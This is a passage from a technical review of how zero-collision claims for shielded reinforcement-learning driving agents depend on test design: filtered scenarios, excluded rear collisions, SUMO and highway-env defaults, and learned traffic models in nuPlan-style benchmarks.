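| No safe plan at the start for sideways movement | 1.13% | 32 |
| Collision attributed to another vehicle | 11.51% | 324 |
| Goal reached | 23.79% | 670 |
| Time ran out | 47.09% | 1,326 |

They dropped the 464 scenarios in the first row, leaving 2,352. They kept the 32 in the second row because a different speed could still allow a safe sideways movement.

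Leaving out the 464 scenarios is correct when checking the proof, which covers only safe starts. But each of these scenarios began with the position and speed of a real motorway driver, who then drove to the end of the recorded path. For about one driver in six, this shield could not find a safe plan from the driver's starting position.

The shield may fail to find a plan where one exists, because it searches a simplified, smaller version of the true set of safe states. It also assumes that the vehicle ahead might brake as hard as physically possible at any moment, whereas drivers who follow closely rely on it not doing so. The result therefore does not mean that one driver in six was about to crash.

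The dropped scenarios probably include much of the closest traffic in the recordings, so removing them makes the test easier. Removing them also hides what the shield does when it has no safe plan. This can happen in the middle of a real drive, for example when another driver cuts in just ahead. Researchers could keep these scenarios and report them separately, which would show how well the fallback works without mixing them into the test of the proof.

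Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, also removed unsafe starts. They studied driving agents that learn by copying recorded human driving instead of by trial and error. They applied the same filter to every method they compared, so it should not have favoured their own in any obvious way, but all the collision rates describe only drives that began safely.

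### Leaving out collisions from behind

Krasowski and colleagues excluded every scenario with a collision that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as one in which another vehicle drove into its rear. Recorded vehicles cannot respond to the ego vehicle, so counting these collisions would blame the agent for a fault in the simulator. The car in the earlier example had 4.5 seconds to slow down and never did.

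But some of the excluded collisions could also have happened on a real road. A driver who is following closely or looking away may not react in time if the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. Log replay cannot distinguish these cases from false collisions, because the replayed follower never reacts to the agent. Excluding them all removes any evidence about whether the agent brakes in a way that endangers the people behind it.

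Replayed cars can't react when the ego vehicle brakes, which is a particular concern for shielded agents because braking is one of the main things a shield does. When Wang and Althoff's shield has no safe plans left, an emergency planner chooses between full braking and full acceleration. If it chooses full braking, a replayed car close behind will probably hit the ego vehicle. The study would presumably attribute the collision to the other vehicle, even though the shield's braking led to it.

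The exclusion can affect many runs. The study attributed 324 collisions to other vehicles, which is 13.8% of the 2,352 scenarios left after unsafe starts were removed. A sensible driver would probably have a lower rate, because random actions include a lot of needless braking and no human was there to react to it. Still, the figure shows that a study can report zero collisions caused by the ego vehicle even when many scenarios end in a collision. The study does not explain in detail how it decided which vehicle was at fault, and the lane-changing study does not give the number of scenarios it excluded.

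Publishing the excluded collisions separately, with and without the shield, would help. Log replay would exaggerate the number of these collisions in both cases, but if the same driver were hit from behind much more often with the shield on, the way the shield brakes should be investigated.

Geiger and Straehle deleted each vehicle from the simulation once it was behind the ego vehicle. The remaining vehicles followed their recorded highD paths. The probability of crashing or leaving the road was 0.00 with their shield, which they call a safety layer, and between 0.11 and 0.22 for the comparison methods without one.

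They call this "substantial filtering" and give two reasons for it. First, the ego vehicle is not to blame when another car hits it from behind. Second, if the shield had to allow for a driver who might ram the ego vehicle from behind on purpose, most starting positions could already count as unsafe, leaving the agent unable to do anything useful.

The argument about ramming is a convincing reason for the shield to ignore such behaviour when it plans, but a much weaker reason to delete the vehicles from the test. The researchers could have let the shield ignore the cars behind, kept those cars in the simulation, and reported any collisions with them in a separate column.

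Deleting the vehicles behind the ego vehicle removes some collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault. If the agent overtakes a truck and pulls back in only 2 metres ahead of it, the truck has already been deleted and the manoeuvre counts as safe. Similarly, if the agent moves left into the path of a faster car approaching from behind, the simulator has no car there and records no collision.

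In the lane-changing study, the shield checks the distance to the following vehicle when the ego vehicle changes lanes, and following vehicles stay in the simulation. A collision caused by cutting in could therefore count against the agent, provided the researchers attributed it correctly. That study's zero covers more of the possible motorway collisions than the imitation study's 0.00.

The imitation study is still useful for comparing methods, because every method drove in the same filtered traffic. The safety layer clearly prevented road departures and crashes with vehicles ahead or alongside, even when the researchers added it only for the test, to a driver trained without it. The 0.00 does not cover traffic approaching from behind.

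### Zero in training or in unseen scenarios

Wang and Althoff used 70% of their scenarios for training and set aside 30% for testing, and said they would evaluate trained agents on the test scenarios. However, their zero-collision claim is that the shielded agent never caused a collision or left the road during training. The accompanying graphs also show training scenarios, and they give no separate collision rate for the trained, shielded agent on the test scenarios.

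This gap would be serious for an agent without a shield. A learned driver can do well on scenarios it has practised and badly on new ones, so researchers hold some back for testing. A shield of this kind does not learn from the scenarios and carries out the same calculation in all of them, so there is less reason to expect its collision rate to rise in new ones.

The random-action runs support this. They covered the whole collection before any training, and none ended in a collision that the study attributed to the ego vehicle. Training is also a hard test of a shield in one respect, because the driver starts out acting almost at random. Without the shield, agents using the same vehicle model crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of training.

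The missing test matters more for the driver's usefulness, because the training results cannot show how often the shielded agent would reach its goal in scenarios it had not practised. It could succeed much less often than in training, even if the shield still prevented every collision it was designed to prevent.

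## Tests against scripted traffic in SUMO, highway-env and CARLA

Scripted vehicles slow down when the ego vehicle pulls in front of them, which the recorded vehicles in log replay cannot do. Researchers can also add vehicles to the road, or rerun the same starting position with a different driver or with the shield off.

With scripted traffic, a zero-collision result may be partly due to the formulas that control the other vehicles. In one widely used simulator, a default setting may also contribute.

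### How scripted vehicles choose their speed

SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator. Its default formula for following another vehicle comes from Stefan Krauss, whose 1998 doctoral thesis has the subtitle "Investigation of collision free vehicle dynamics". The formula rearranges the safe-distance formula from the section on proofs to give the highest speed at which the follower can still stop in time for a given gap.

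In its basic form, the follower is safe if its reaction distance plus its braking distance is no longer than the gap plus the leader's braking distance:

v × τ + v² ÷ (2b) ≤ g + v_l² ÷ (2b)

Here v and v_l are the speeds of the follower and the leader, g is the gap, b is the braking rate of both vehicles and τ is the time the follower allows itself. Solving for the largest permitted v gives:

v_safe = −bτ + √(b²τ² + v_l² + 2bg)

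If the leader is travelling at 20 m/s, b is 5 m/s² and τ is one second, the safe speed at a gap of 20 metres is 20 m/s. If another car cuts in at the same speed and leaves a gap of 15 metres, the safe speed falls to 19 m/s and the follower slows at its next update.

According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the default model should never let the gap fall below a set minimum, normally 2.5 metres. The gap can still fall below it if a researcher chooses unsuitable settings, such as a τ shorter than the simulator's time step.

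The intelligent driver model, which highway-env uses, gives an acceleration instead of a safe speed, as *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* explains. highway-env's *Behavior* page gives the formula in two parts:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (d* ÷ d)²]

d* = d₀ + T × v + v × Δv ÷ (2√(ab))

The first part of the bracket makes the vehicle speed up until it reaches its target speed v₀. The last part makes it brake, and the braking grows with the square of d* ÷ d, where d is the actual distance to the vehicle ahead and d* is the desired distance. The desired distance has a fixed part d₀, a part for the time gap T, and a part that grows with Δv, the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the one ahead.

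By default, a is 3 m/s², b is 5 m/s², T is 1.5 seconds, δ is 4 and d₀ is 10 metres. d₀ includes a car length of 5 metres, so the desired gap in front of a stationary car is 5 metres. highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* also limits braking to 6 m/s².

The simulated drivers are nearly identical. The built-in function for varying them changes only δ, which affects how they approach their target speed. Every driver still has the same 1.5-second target gap, so the test has no tailgaters unless the researcher adds some.

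### A cut-in that the follower survives

In this example, which uses highway-env's default values, a scripted car is travelling at its target speed of 30 m/s. The ego vehicle moves into its lane at 20 m/s, leaving 10 metres of free road between them, and stays at that speed.

This is a very dangerous manoeuvre. The safe-distance formula in the 2020 lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues would have required 31 metres. Adding the car length, d is 15 metres, and the desired distance is:

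d* = 10 + 1.5 × 30 + (30 × 10) ÷ (2√15) ≈ 93.7 metres

acceleration = 3 × [1 − 1 − (93.7 ÷ 15)²] ≈ −117 m/s²

No car can brake at twelve times the acceleration of gravity, so the simulator applies its limit of 6 m/s². Losing 10 m/s at that rate takes 1.7 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres. If the follower reacts instantly, it avoids the ego vehicle by 1.7 metres, and the test records no collision.

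Everything depends on how quickly the follower reacts:

| Delay before the follower brakes | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds (one highway-env time step) | Misses by 1.0 metre |
| 0.2 seconds | Hits the ego vehicle at 2 m/s |
| 0.5 seconds | Hits the ego vehicle at 6.3 m/s |
| 1 second | Hits the ego vehicle at 10 m/s, without having braked |

The ego vehicle drives identically in all four rows, but its cut-in causes a serious crash when the follower takes a second to react. The simulator's follower reacts quickly enough to avoid a collision, so the same cut-in counts towards a zero-collision result.

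Reaction time in SUMO also depends on the length of the time step, which is one second by default. SUMO sets each vehicle's speed from the state of the traffic at the previous step, so the step length is the shortest possible reaction time. According to SUMO's documentation, steps of a fraction of a second produce very low effective reaction times unless the researcher separately sets how often drivers make decisions. Otherwise, shortening the step to move the ego vehicle more smoothly also makes every other driver react faster.

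### Scripted vehicles rarely cut in

The shield also has to deal with vehicles that move in front of the ego vehicle, and scripted vehicles do this very politely. In highway-env they choose lanes with a rule called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change". A vehicle changes lane only if two conditions hold:

- The new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit, which is 2 m/s² by default.
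- The change gains enough acceleration, at least 0.2 m/s² by default. The rule can also weigh the effect on other drivers, but the default weight is zero.

If changing lanes would put a scripted vehicle directly ahead of the ego vehicle, the scripted vehicle calculates how hard the ego vehicle would brake if it followed the intelligent driver model. It stays in its lane if the result is above 2 m/s².

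The first condition stops scripted vehicles from changing lane close in front of the ego vehicle. If both are travelling at 25 m/s and that is also the ego vehicle's target speed, the desired distance is 47.5 metres, and the predicted braking stays within 2 m/s² only if the actual distance is at least 58 metres. Subtracting a car length leaves about 53 metres of free road. At the same speeds, the safe-distance formula with a reaction time of 0.32 seconds requires only 8 metres. A shield that uses this formula would therefore have more than six times the room it needs whenever a scripted vehicle changed lane in front of it.

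A highway-env test with default traffic therefore contains almost none of the sharp cut-ins that shields are designed to handle. In CARLA, Yan and colleagues' agent had no collisions until it faced forced cut-ins of this kind.

Researchers can make scripted drivers drive less safely. highway-env includes "aggressive" and "defensive" vehicle types. SUMO has settings that make drivers accept smaller gaps, misjudge how hard others can brake, run red lights, or ignore vehicles with priority at a chosen rate. Researchers who report zero collisions in SUMO or highway-env should state whether they changed any of these settings.

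### What SUMO counts as a collision

SUMO's default count is stricter than physical contact on an open road, but at junctions it records nothing.

On an open road, SUMO registers a collision whenever the gap between two vehicles falls below the following vehicle's minimum gap, normally 2.5 metres. An ego vehicle that stops 2 metres behind a queue therefore counts as having collided, even though it touched nothing. The developers chose this definition to catch faults in the default driver model. Researchers can change one setting so that SUMO counts only contact.

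SUMO checks for overlapping vehicles at junctions only if the researcher turns on an option. Otherwise, two cars can drive through each other there without SUMO recording a collision. At junctions of SUMO's "unregulated" type, the check detects no collisions even with the option on.

SUMO's default response to a collision can hide it further. The simulator moves the rear vehicle to the next stretch of road on its route, which the documentation calls teleporting, and the simulation continues. An ego vehicle that hits the car ahead can therefore still reach its goal, and a study that counted arrivals without checking the collision record would score that run as a success. For collisions between vehicles and pedestrians, SUMO only issues a warning by default.

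A zero-collision result from a SUMO motorway test is therefore conservative, provided the researchers read the collision record. For a junction test, readers need to know whether the researchers turned on the extra check or measured collisions another way.

### SUMO's built-in second shield

Learned drivers usually control a vehicle in SUMO through TraCI, an interface that lets an outside program send commands during the simulation. By default, SUMO checks those commands before carrying them out.

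SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* page describes two settings that decide what happens to them. The first is the speed mode. Its default value, 31, switches on every check:

- The vehicle may not go faster than the speed its car-following model considers safe.
- It may not exceed its limits on acceleration and braking.
- It gives way to approaching vehicles that have priority at a junction.
- It brakes hard, if necessary, to avoid passing a red light.

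If a learned driver asks for 30 m/s with a stationary queue 20 metres ahead, SUMO will slow the car down anyway.

The second setting is the lane-change mode, which defaults to 1621. This default treats a commanded lane change as urgent, so both the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic adjust their speeds to make it possible. But the ego vehicle must still respect the other vehicles' speeds and braking gaps, and it waits if there isn't enough room.

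Together, these defaults act as a second shield. According to SUMO's instructions for causing collisions on purpose, a researcher must first disable the checks to cause one by commanding an unsafe speed or lane change.

If the checks are left on, it is hard to tell what the shield contributed, because the same driver would hardly ever crash without it. When a paper doesn't report its settings, the unshielded driver's collision rate offers a clue. If that driver collided often on an open road, the researchers had probably turned off at least some of the checks. If it hardly ever collided, SUMO may have done more than the shield to prevent the shielded driver's collisions.

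Some studies avoid the problem by calculating the ego vehicle's movement in their own software and using SUMO only to place it on the road. The basic command for placing a vehicle along a lane does not check for collisions, so these studies have no second shield.

### The default test in highway-env

highway-env seems to give the ego vehicle no comparable protection, since unshielded drivers crash in it regularly. Its defaults affect the results in other ways. In the standard highway-env motorway task, the ego vehicle shares four lanes with 50 vehicles that follow the intelligent driver model. An episode lasts 40 seconds and the agent makes one decision per second, so a whole test consists of 40 decisions. A car averaging 25 m/s covers one kilometre in that time.

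At one decision per second, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 metres between decisions, and a shield that runs only when the agent decides cannot respond to anything that happens in between.

The agent's reward for speed rises from 0 at 20 m/s to a maximum of 0.4 at 30 m/s. A collision carries a penalty of 1.

In highway-env, an episode ends when the ego vehicle crashes or time runs out. A crash between two other vehicles does not end it, even if the ego vehicle caused the crash by braking suddenly. A faster version of the task, which many researchers might prefer for training, checks only for collisions that involve a vehicle the agent controls, so a pile-up behind the ego vehicle would not appear in the results.

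### Zero collisions at junctions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) tested a shielded agent turning left at a junction without traffic lights. The agent had to avoid a pedestrian, another car, or both. The other car yielded to the pedestrian and, when turning left, to other vehicles. Otherwise it followed the intelligent driver model, with some random variation in its acceleration.

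The shield divides the road into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s. For each possible action in each situation, it calculates the chance of completing the turn without a collision, assuming the car drives as safely as possible afterwards. The agent may choose only from actions with a chance above 0.9999. If there are none, the car takes the safest action available.

The table gives the collision rate across 10,000 simulated runs and the average number of time steps taken to complete the turn.

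| Driver | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0.00%, 77 steps | 0.00%, 76 steps | 0.00%, 87 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
| Learned driver without shield | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
| Learned driver with shield | 0.00%, 17 steps | 0.00%, 22 steps | 0.00%, 28 steps |

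The untrained driver in the first row picked at random from the permitted actions and also had no collisions. The safety therefore comes entirely from the shield. Learning makes the driver faster, and in the hardest case it cut the time for the turn from 87 steps to 28.

The test also produced collisions for the shield to prevent. The unshielded driver's rate of 0.96% is about 96 collisions in 10,000 runs, many more than the 10 in 2,000 that Kochdumper and colleagues' unshielded agent had in recorded traffic. The hand-written rules, which resemble those of the simulated car, did even worse. Scripted traffic can evidently produce many collisions at a junction, where vehicles cross paths instead of following each other.

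The result is limited because the shield relies on a model of how other road users move, and the simulated road users apparently followed that same model. Bouton and colleagues note that the model must be conservative for the results to hold in the real world. The shield also had access to the other car's intended turning direction, which a real car would have to estimate.

The layout of the test also made collisions easier to avoid. When a car and a pedestrian were both present, the researchers calculated the permitted actions for each separately and kept only the actions on both lists. If the lists had no action in common, the ego vehicle braked hard, which they describe as always safe in this scenario. The only other car came from the cross street, so no car could hit the ego vehicle from behind when it braked.

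Bouton and colleagues recorded no collisions, but they point out that their method guarantees safety only with a probability of 0.9999 and that collisions may occur in a larger number of runs.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained agents to turn at a similar junction in SUMO, where traffic followed the intelligent driver model. Their shield predicts each traffic vehicle's path by assuming it will keep its current speed, then adds a margin for error that grows over time. The ego vehicle has three possible accelerations, and the shield blocks any that would bring it into the predicted path of another vehicle at the same time, including the margin. If all three are blocked, the ego vehicle waits.

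Each network trained on 20,000 simulated turns with no recorded collisions. The guarantee is much weaker than this result. In the worked example, a vehicle leaves its predicted area with a probability of up to about 0.9%, and that bound holds only if the other drivers are not hostile.

Several features of the test made collisions unlikely. The ego vehicle started from a standstill and could always wait. A new vehicle appeared on average once every ten seconds, which is light traffic. The 20-second time limit began only when the shield first found a safe action, so every trial contained at least one opportunity to go.

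The paper does not state whether SUMO's junction check was on, or which speed mode the researchers used. They measured the distance between vehicles separately, and the smallest in training was 4 metres. If that is the gap between the vehicles' bodies and not between their centres, it rules out any contact, whatever SUMO recorded. The speed mode is a more serious concern because SUMO's own rules for giving way could have prevented some collisions, and there was no unshielded driver for comparison.

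Isele and colleagues also measured how long other vehicles spent braking, which most of these studies leave out. They attributed all of this braking to the ego vehicle. One network learned to minimize it, and another learned to stay as far from other vehicles as possible. The first caused less braking but passed closer to other cars, because pulling out close to the car in front is the best way to avoid disturbing the car behind.

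The cut-in in the earlier example caused no collisions, but the follower braked at the simulator's limit for at least 1.7 seconds. Reporting the hardest braking that the ego vehicle forced on any other vehicle would reveal such cases and show how much a zero collision count depended on the scripted drivers' reactions.

### A language model on the motorway

In *SanDRA*, the language model ranks three combinations of speed and lane, and the shield carries out the first that passes its check. If none passes, the car brakes.

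The researchers tested it in highway-env against DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without this kind of check. All drivers faced the same ten starting situations in each of three traffic settings, with three runs per situation. A run counts as a success if the driver finishes it without a collision.

| Driver | Four lanes, density 2 | Four lanes, density 3 | Five lanes, density 3 | Average distance | Share of steps spent on emergency braking |
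|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 95–117 m | – |
| *SanDRA*, most likely paths | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 94–114 m | 6.5–7.3% |
| *SanDRA*, most likely paths and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 68–84 m | 25.0–26.1% |
| *SanDRA*, set-based prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86–114 m | 3.8–7.9% |
| *SanDRA*, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70–86 m | 25.8–26.9% |

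Being able to change the traffic density is useful because testing only in the lightest traffic could have made the shield seem unnecessary. DiLu crashed in 2 of 30 runs at that density, but in 14 of 30 with the same number of lanes and less space between vehicles.

In the densest setting, 8 of 30 runs ended in a collision when the shield checked each action only against the most likely path of every other vehicle. Adding traffic rules reduced this to one run. With set-based prediction, which covers every permitted movement, there were no collisions in any setting, with or without the rules.

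This test is better than most in one respect. Most situations started with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, and the researchers kept them, whereas several studies using recorded traffic removed such starts.

But each run lasted only six seconds (30 steps of 0.2 seconds), compared with highway-env's default of 40 seconds. The 90 runs with set-based prediction and no traffic rules add up to nine minutes of driving. They cover only ten random starting situations per setting, and repeated runs of the same situation differ in little except the language model's answers.

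The shield's set-based prediction also assumed that other vehicles could accelerate at up to 12 m/s², twice the 6 m/s² limit in highway-env. The scripted cars could not violate that assumption, so the absence of collisions mainly shows that the software works, including in dense traffic.

The shield's braking deserves more attention than its collision rate. One of the traffic rules the researchers checked forbids sudden braking without good reason, and they counted the shield's emergency braking as a good reason. With set-based prediction alone, the car complied in only 14 to 16 of the 30 steps on average. DiLu complied in 15 to 24, even though many of its runs ended early in a crash. The researchers explain that set-based prediction keeps larger gaps, which often leads to unnecessary braking.

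This habit does little harm in highway-env, because the car behind adjusts within a fraction of a second. In log replay, it would probably have caused many rear-end collisions.

### A straight road in CARLA

Zoon (2021) tested two shields in CARLA for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*. One predicts the state an action would lead to and checks whether that state is safe. The other compares the action with that of a simple driver already known to be safe, and permits only actions within a certain range of the driver's.

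The agent had to learn to drive straight in the first scenario and to avoid hitting other vehicles on a straight road in the second. Agents using either shield had no collisions during or after training, and they drove about as efficiently as an unshielded agent or better.

A straight road has no crossing traffic, so this zero-collision result covers a small part of driving. The thesis's work on training is more useful. Krasowski and colleagues had found that agents trained with a shield drove badly once it was off, and Zoon tried two remedies. One adds made-up experiences to the training data, and the other changes the loss function. With both, the agent learned to stop proposing unsafe actions. If this also works in more complicated traffic, the car would depend less on its shield.

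### Avoiding collisions by driving slowly

Scripted traffic makes it easy to avoid collisions by driving slowly or not at all. Suppose the ego vehicle stops in a motorway lane while a highway-env car approaches at its target speed of 30 m/s. The intelligent driver model's desired distance is then 171 metres, and at that distance the car is already braking at 3 m/s². It needs 150 metres to stop at that rate, so it stops before reaching the ego vehicle, provided the lane between them is clear.

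An agent can learn to avoid collisions by staying still. When Bouton and colleagues raised the collision penalty to five times the reward for completing the turn, their unshielded agent stayed at its starting position and never entered the junction, which would have given it a perfect collision record. The highest penalty that still produced a useful agent was 1.5 times the reward. The shielded agent was safe and reasonably fast without any adjustment to the penalty.

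A shield can have a similar effect. In *SanDRA*, the success rate was already 100% before traffic rules were added to the set-based check, and adding them reduced the distance travelled by 16% to 25%. In the densest setting, the car covered 70 metres in six seconds, an average of less than 12 m/s. *SanDRA* attributes this mainly to the starting positions, since the car often had to brake for the first few steps to create a legal gap. The loss would probably be smaller over 40 seconds.

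These agents were at least moving, and readers can check the distances they covered. Where a highway-env study gives no distances, readers can compare agents by the simulator's speed reward, because an agent that scores close to zero has spent nearly the whole test at 20 m/s or less.

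## The same driver tested against different kinds of traffic

Studies that use recorded traffic usually also differ from those that use scripted traffic in their drivers, roads and goals, so comparing their collision rates reveals little about the effect of the traffic. To isolate that effect, researchers have to keep the driver and the starting situations the same and change only the rule that moves the other vehicles. Few studies have done this, and most of the drivers they tested had no shield, so the results are only indirect evidence about shielded agents.

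### Fewer collisions from behind, more waiting

Researchers at the self-driving division of Lyft, a ride-hailing company, ran an early experiment of this kind. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested the same driver in log replay and in simulated traffic controlled by a neural network, which was trained on 1,000 hours of recorded driving. At each step, the network takes in an overhead view of the scene around one vehicle and sets that vehicle's steering and speed. The tested driver had learned by copying human driving and had no shield.

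| Error | Log replay | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rear collisions | 60 | 2 |
| Side collisions | 4 | 9 |
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Passiveness, such as not starting at a green light | 32 | 124 |

Rear collisions fell because the learned vehicles slow down or stop behind the ego vehicle. The researchers found two kinds of rear collision in log replay. In some, the ego vehicle drove slightly slower than the human had in the recording, and the replayed car behind ran into it. In others, the driver had made a real mistake, such as staying put at a green light. Learned traffic prevented both kinds, so some real mistakes were no longer counted as collisions and probably showed up as passiveness instead.

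That explains only part of the rise in passiveness, which went up by 92 cases while rear collisions fell by 58. The researchers found that the driver would not set off at a junction while the cars around it were standing still. In log replay, those cars moved off as they had in the recording, which prompted the driver to start. In learned traffic, they could stay still, and the driver kept waiting. The traffic model has the same flaw because it also learned by imitation. It may therefore be partly responsible for some of the 124 cases, but log replay could not have shown that the driver depends on its neighbours.

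Bergamini and colleagues do not explain the rise in side collisions. One possible cause is that learned vehicles sometimes go where no vehicle went in the recording. After five seconds, they were on average 3 metres from the real vehicles' positions, even when the ego vehicle followed its recorded path exactly. The rise could also be due to chance. If both kinds of traffic were equally likely to produce a side collision, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about 27% of the time. The fall in rear collisions is far too large to be due to chance.

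In a separate test, the researchers placed a stationary car in front of a moving one in 960 scenes. Replayed vehicles hit the stationary car every time. Learned vehicles avoided it in 97% of scenes, but an attentive human driver should have prevented the remaining 29 or so collisions.

### Scripted and learned vehicles favour different drivers

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a public benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. nuPlan has a replay mode and a reactive mode. In the reactive mode, the other vehicles start with their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre of their lane at a speed set by the intelligent driver model.

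Pedestrians and cyclists stay on their recorded paths in both modes because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. If the ego vehicle reaches a crossing two seconds later than the human driver did, a pedestrian may walk into its side because the recorded path doesn't adjust to the vehicle. A collision with a pedestrian in nuPlan's reactive mode can therefore be a false collision, as in log replay.

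nuPlan gives each drive a score between 0 and 1. It averages the results for progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort, then multiplies the average by factors for more serious errors. An at-fault collision can reduce the score for the whole drive to 0.

Switching from replay to reactive traffic made little difference to the average scores of four unshielded drivers. A driver that goes straight at a constant speed improved from 0.32 to 0.37, and one that uses the intelligent driver model improved from 0.73 to 0.76. Two learned drivers each lost 0.01. One likely reason the changes were small is that nuPlan counts only at-fault collisions, which should exclude many of the false rear-end collisions in replay.

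The averages can hide larger differences in individual cities. The researchers trained one of the learned drivers only on data from Las Vegas and tested it in all four cities. Its score was the same in both modes in Las Vegas and almost the same in Boston, but in reactive traffic it fell from 0.39 to 0.32 in Pittsburgh and from 0.23 to 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the driver using the intelligent driver model may have an unfair advantage in reactive mode, because the surrounding vehicles use a similar formula. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead controlled the surrounding vehicles with a learned traffic model. It uses diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into realistic paths. Only the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle react to it, and the rest replay their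 recordings.

Eight drivers ran on a random set of scenarios and on a hard set of rarer situations. None had a separate shield. PDM-Closed comes closest to having one, because it simulates several possible paths and scores them before choosing one. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned adjustment to PDM-Closed. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the drivers and for the human drivers' recorded paths.

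| Driver | Random set, scripted traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, scripted traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Intelligent driver model (rules) | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
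| RasterModel (learned) | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| Recorded human path | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

On the random set, the eight drivers ranked in the same order in scripted and learned traffic. On the hard set, the two PDM drivers ranked highest in scripted traffic, but Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF ranked above them in learned traffic. PlanTF moved from fifth place to second.

Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based drivers benefit from simple traffic and that learned drivers handle realistic traffic better. Four of the five learned drivers improved, including the two that the table leaves out. The fifth, RasterModel, had its score fall on both sets.

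The human drivers' paths are a useful check on the traffic because they came from real drives. On the random set, they scored only 75.86 in scripted traffic, lower than four of the automated drivers did, but 94.25 with learned vehicles. In one junction scenario the researchers show, the scripted vehicle kept to the centre of its lane and moved into the ego vehicle's path, while the learned vehicle adjusted its turn to avoid a conflict.

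This suggests that the learned traffic is more realistic, but the comparison favours it. The traffic model learned to imitate recorded driving, and many of the vehicles around the ego vehicle were replaying recordings, so a recorded human path should fit in well. Because the learned drivers also trained on recorded driving, they may have an advantage in learned traffic, just as the intelligent driver model may have one among vehicles that use its formula.

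Safety alone does not explain the change in ranking. Peng and colleagues also report how many drives avoided a major failure, such as a severe collision, leaving the road or making almost no progress. On the hard set in learned traffic, PDM-Closed avoided major failures in 80.88% of drives and PlanTF in 79.41%, although PlanTF had the higher score. Peng and colleagues do not give these percentages for scripted traffic, so it is unclear how much of the change in ranking came from collisions.

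The clearest comparison of collisions alone uses Diffusion-Planner in eight-second runs on the hard set. The table shows the rate of collisions involving the ego vehicle.

| Traffic | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Log replay | 1.53% |
| Scripted (intelligent driver model) | 2.33% |
| Learned, with regular updates | 1.45% |
| Learned, without regular updates | 8.92% |

The ego vehicle had more collisions with scripted vehicles than with replayed ones, even though scripted vehicles react to it. Peng and colleagues explain that the intelligent driver model, which controls the scripted vehicles, responds only to the vehicle ahead, so it reacts late when the ego vehicle approaches from another direction. The same model makes collisions rare on a motorway, where most vehicles follow one another. Whether scripted traffic makes a test easier therefore depends on the road.

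The last row shows that training vehicles on recorded traffic is not enough. The vehicles trained this way took new paths instead of the recorded ones but did not adjust them at each step. They collided with the ego vehicle almost six times as often as replayed vehicles did.

### How well learned vehicles react

A vehicle controlled by a learned traffic model can look realistic and still respond badly when the ego vehicle does something that no human did in the recording. *ReactSim-Bench* tests traffic models for this weakness by running them against fixed ego paths, so it does not test a driver or a shield. The ego vehicle speeds up, slows down or stops in 937 of the 2,636 scenarios, goes in a different direction in 799, and takes a different lateral position on the road in 900.

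In log replay, 83% of the scenarios had at least one collision with the ego vehicle. The table compares replay with six traffic models. The first column counts vehicles that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault. The second column gives distances from a separate test in which the traffic model controlled every vehicle, including the ego vehicle.

| Traffic | At-fault vehicles per 100 scenarios | Average distance from recorded paths | Implausible acceleration | Implausible steering |
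|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 98.3 | – | 0.16% | 2.51% |
| MTR | 14.6 | 2.55 m | 0.64% | 14.29% |
| CTG | 62.0 | 1.94 m | 10.87% | 7.08% |
| VBD | 22.8 | 1.16 m | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| SMART | 14.2 | 0.80 m | 9.74% | 4.83% |
| CATK | 14.3 | 0.80 m | 10.25% | 5.02% |
| TrajTok | 14.1 | 0.83 m | 3.23% | 3.93% |

Even the best traffic models produced about 14 at-fault vehicles per 100 scenarios. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so the number should be lower in ordinary traffic. Still, if a study counted every collision against the driver under test, its total would include some that the traffic model caused.

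The results also show that more realistic traffic doesn't always react better to the ego vehicle. MTR strayed furthest from the recorded paths but was among the best at avoiding the ego vehicle. CTG stayed closer to the recordings but hit the ego vehicle more than four times as often as MTR. The researchers also cite CATK, which was slightly more realistic than SMART but reacted slightly worse. That difference is about two vehicles in the whole test, so it is weak evidence.

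All six models learned from recordings in which a human drove the ego vehicle, so they had little chance to learn how to respond when it drives differently. TrajTok produced 1 at-fault vehicle per 100 scenarios when it controlled every vehicle, and 14 when the ego vehicle followed its own path.

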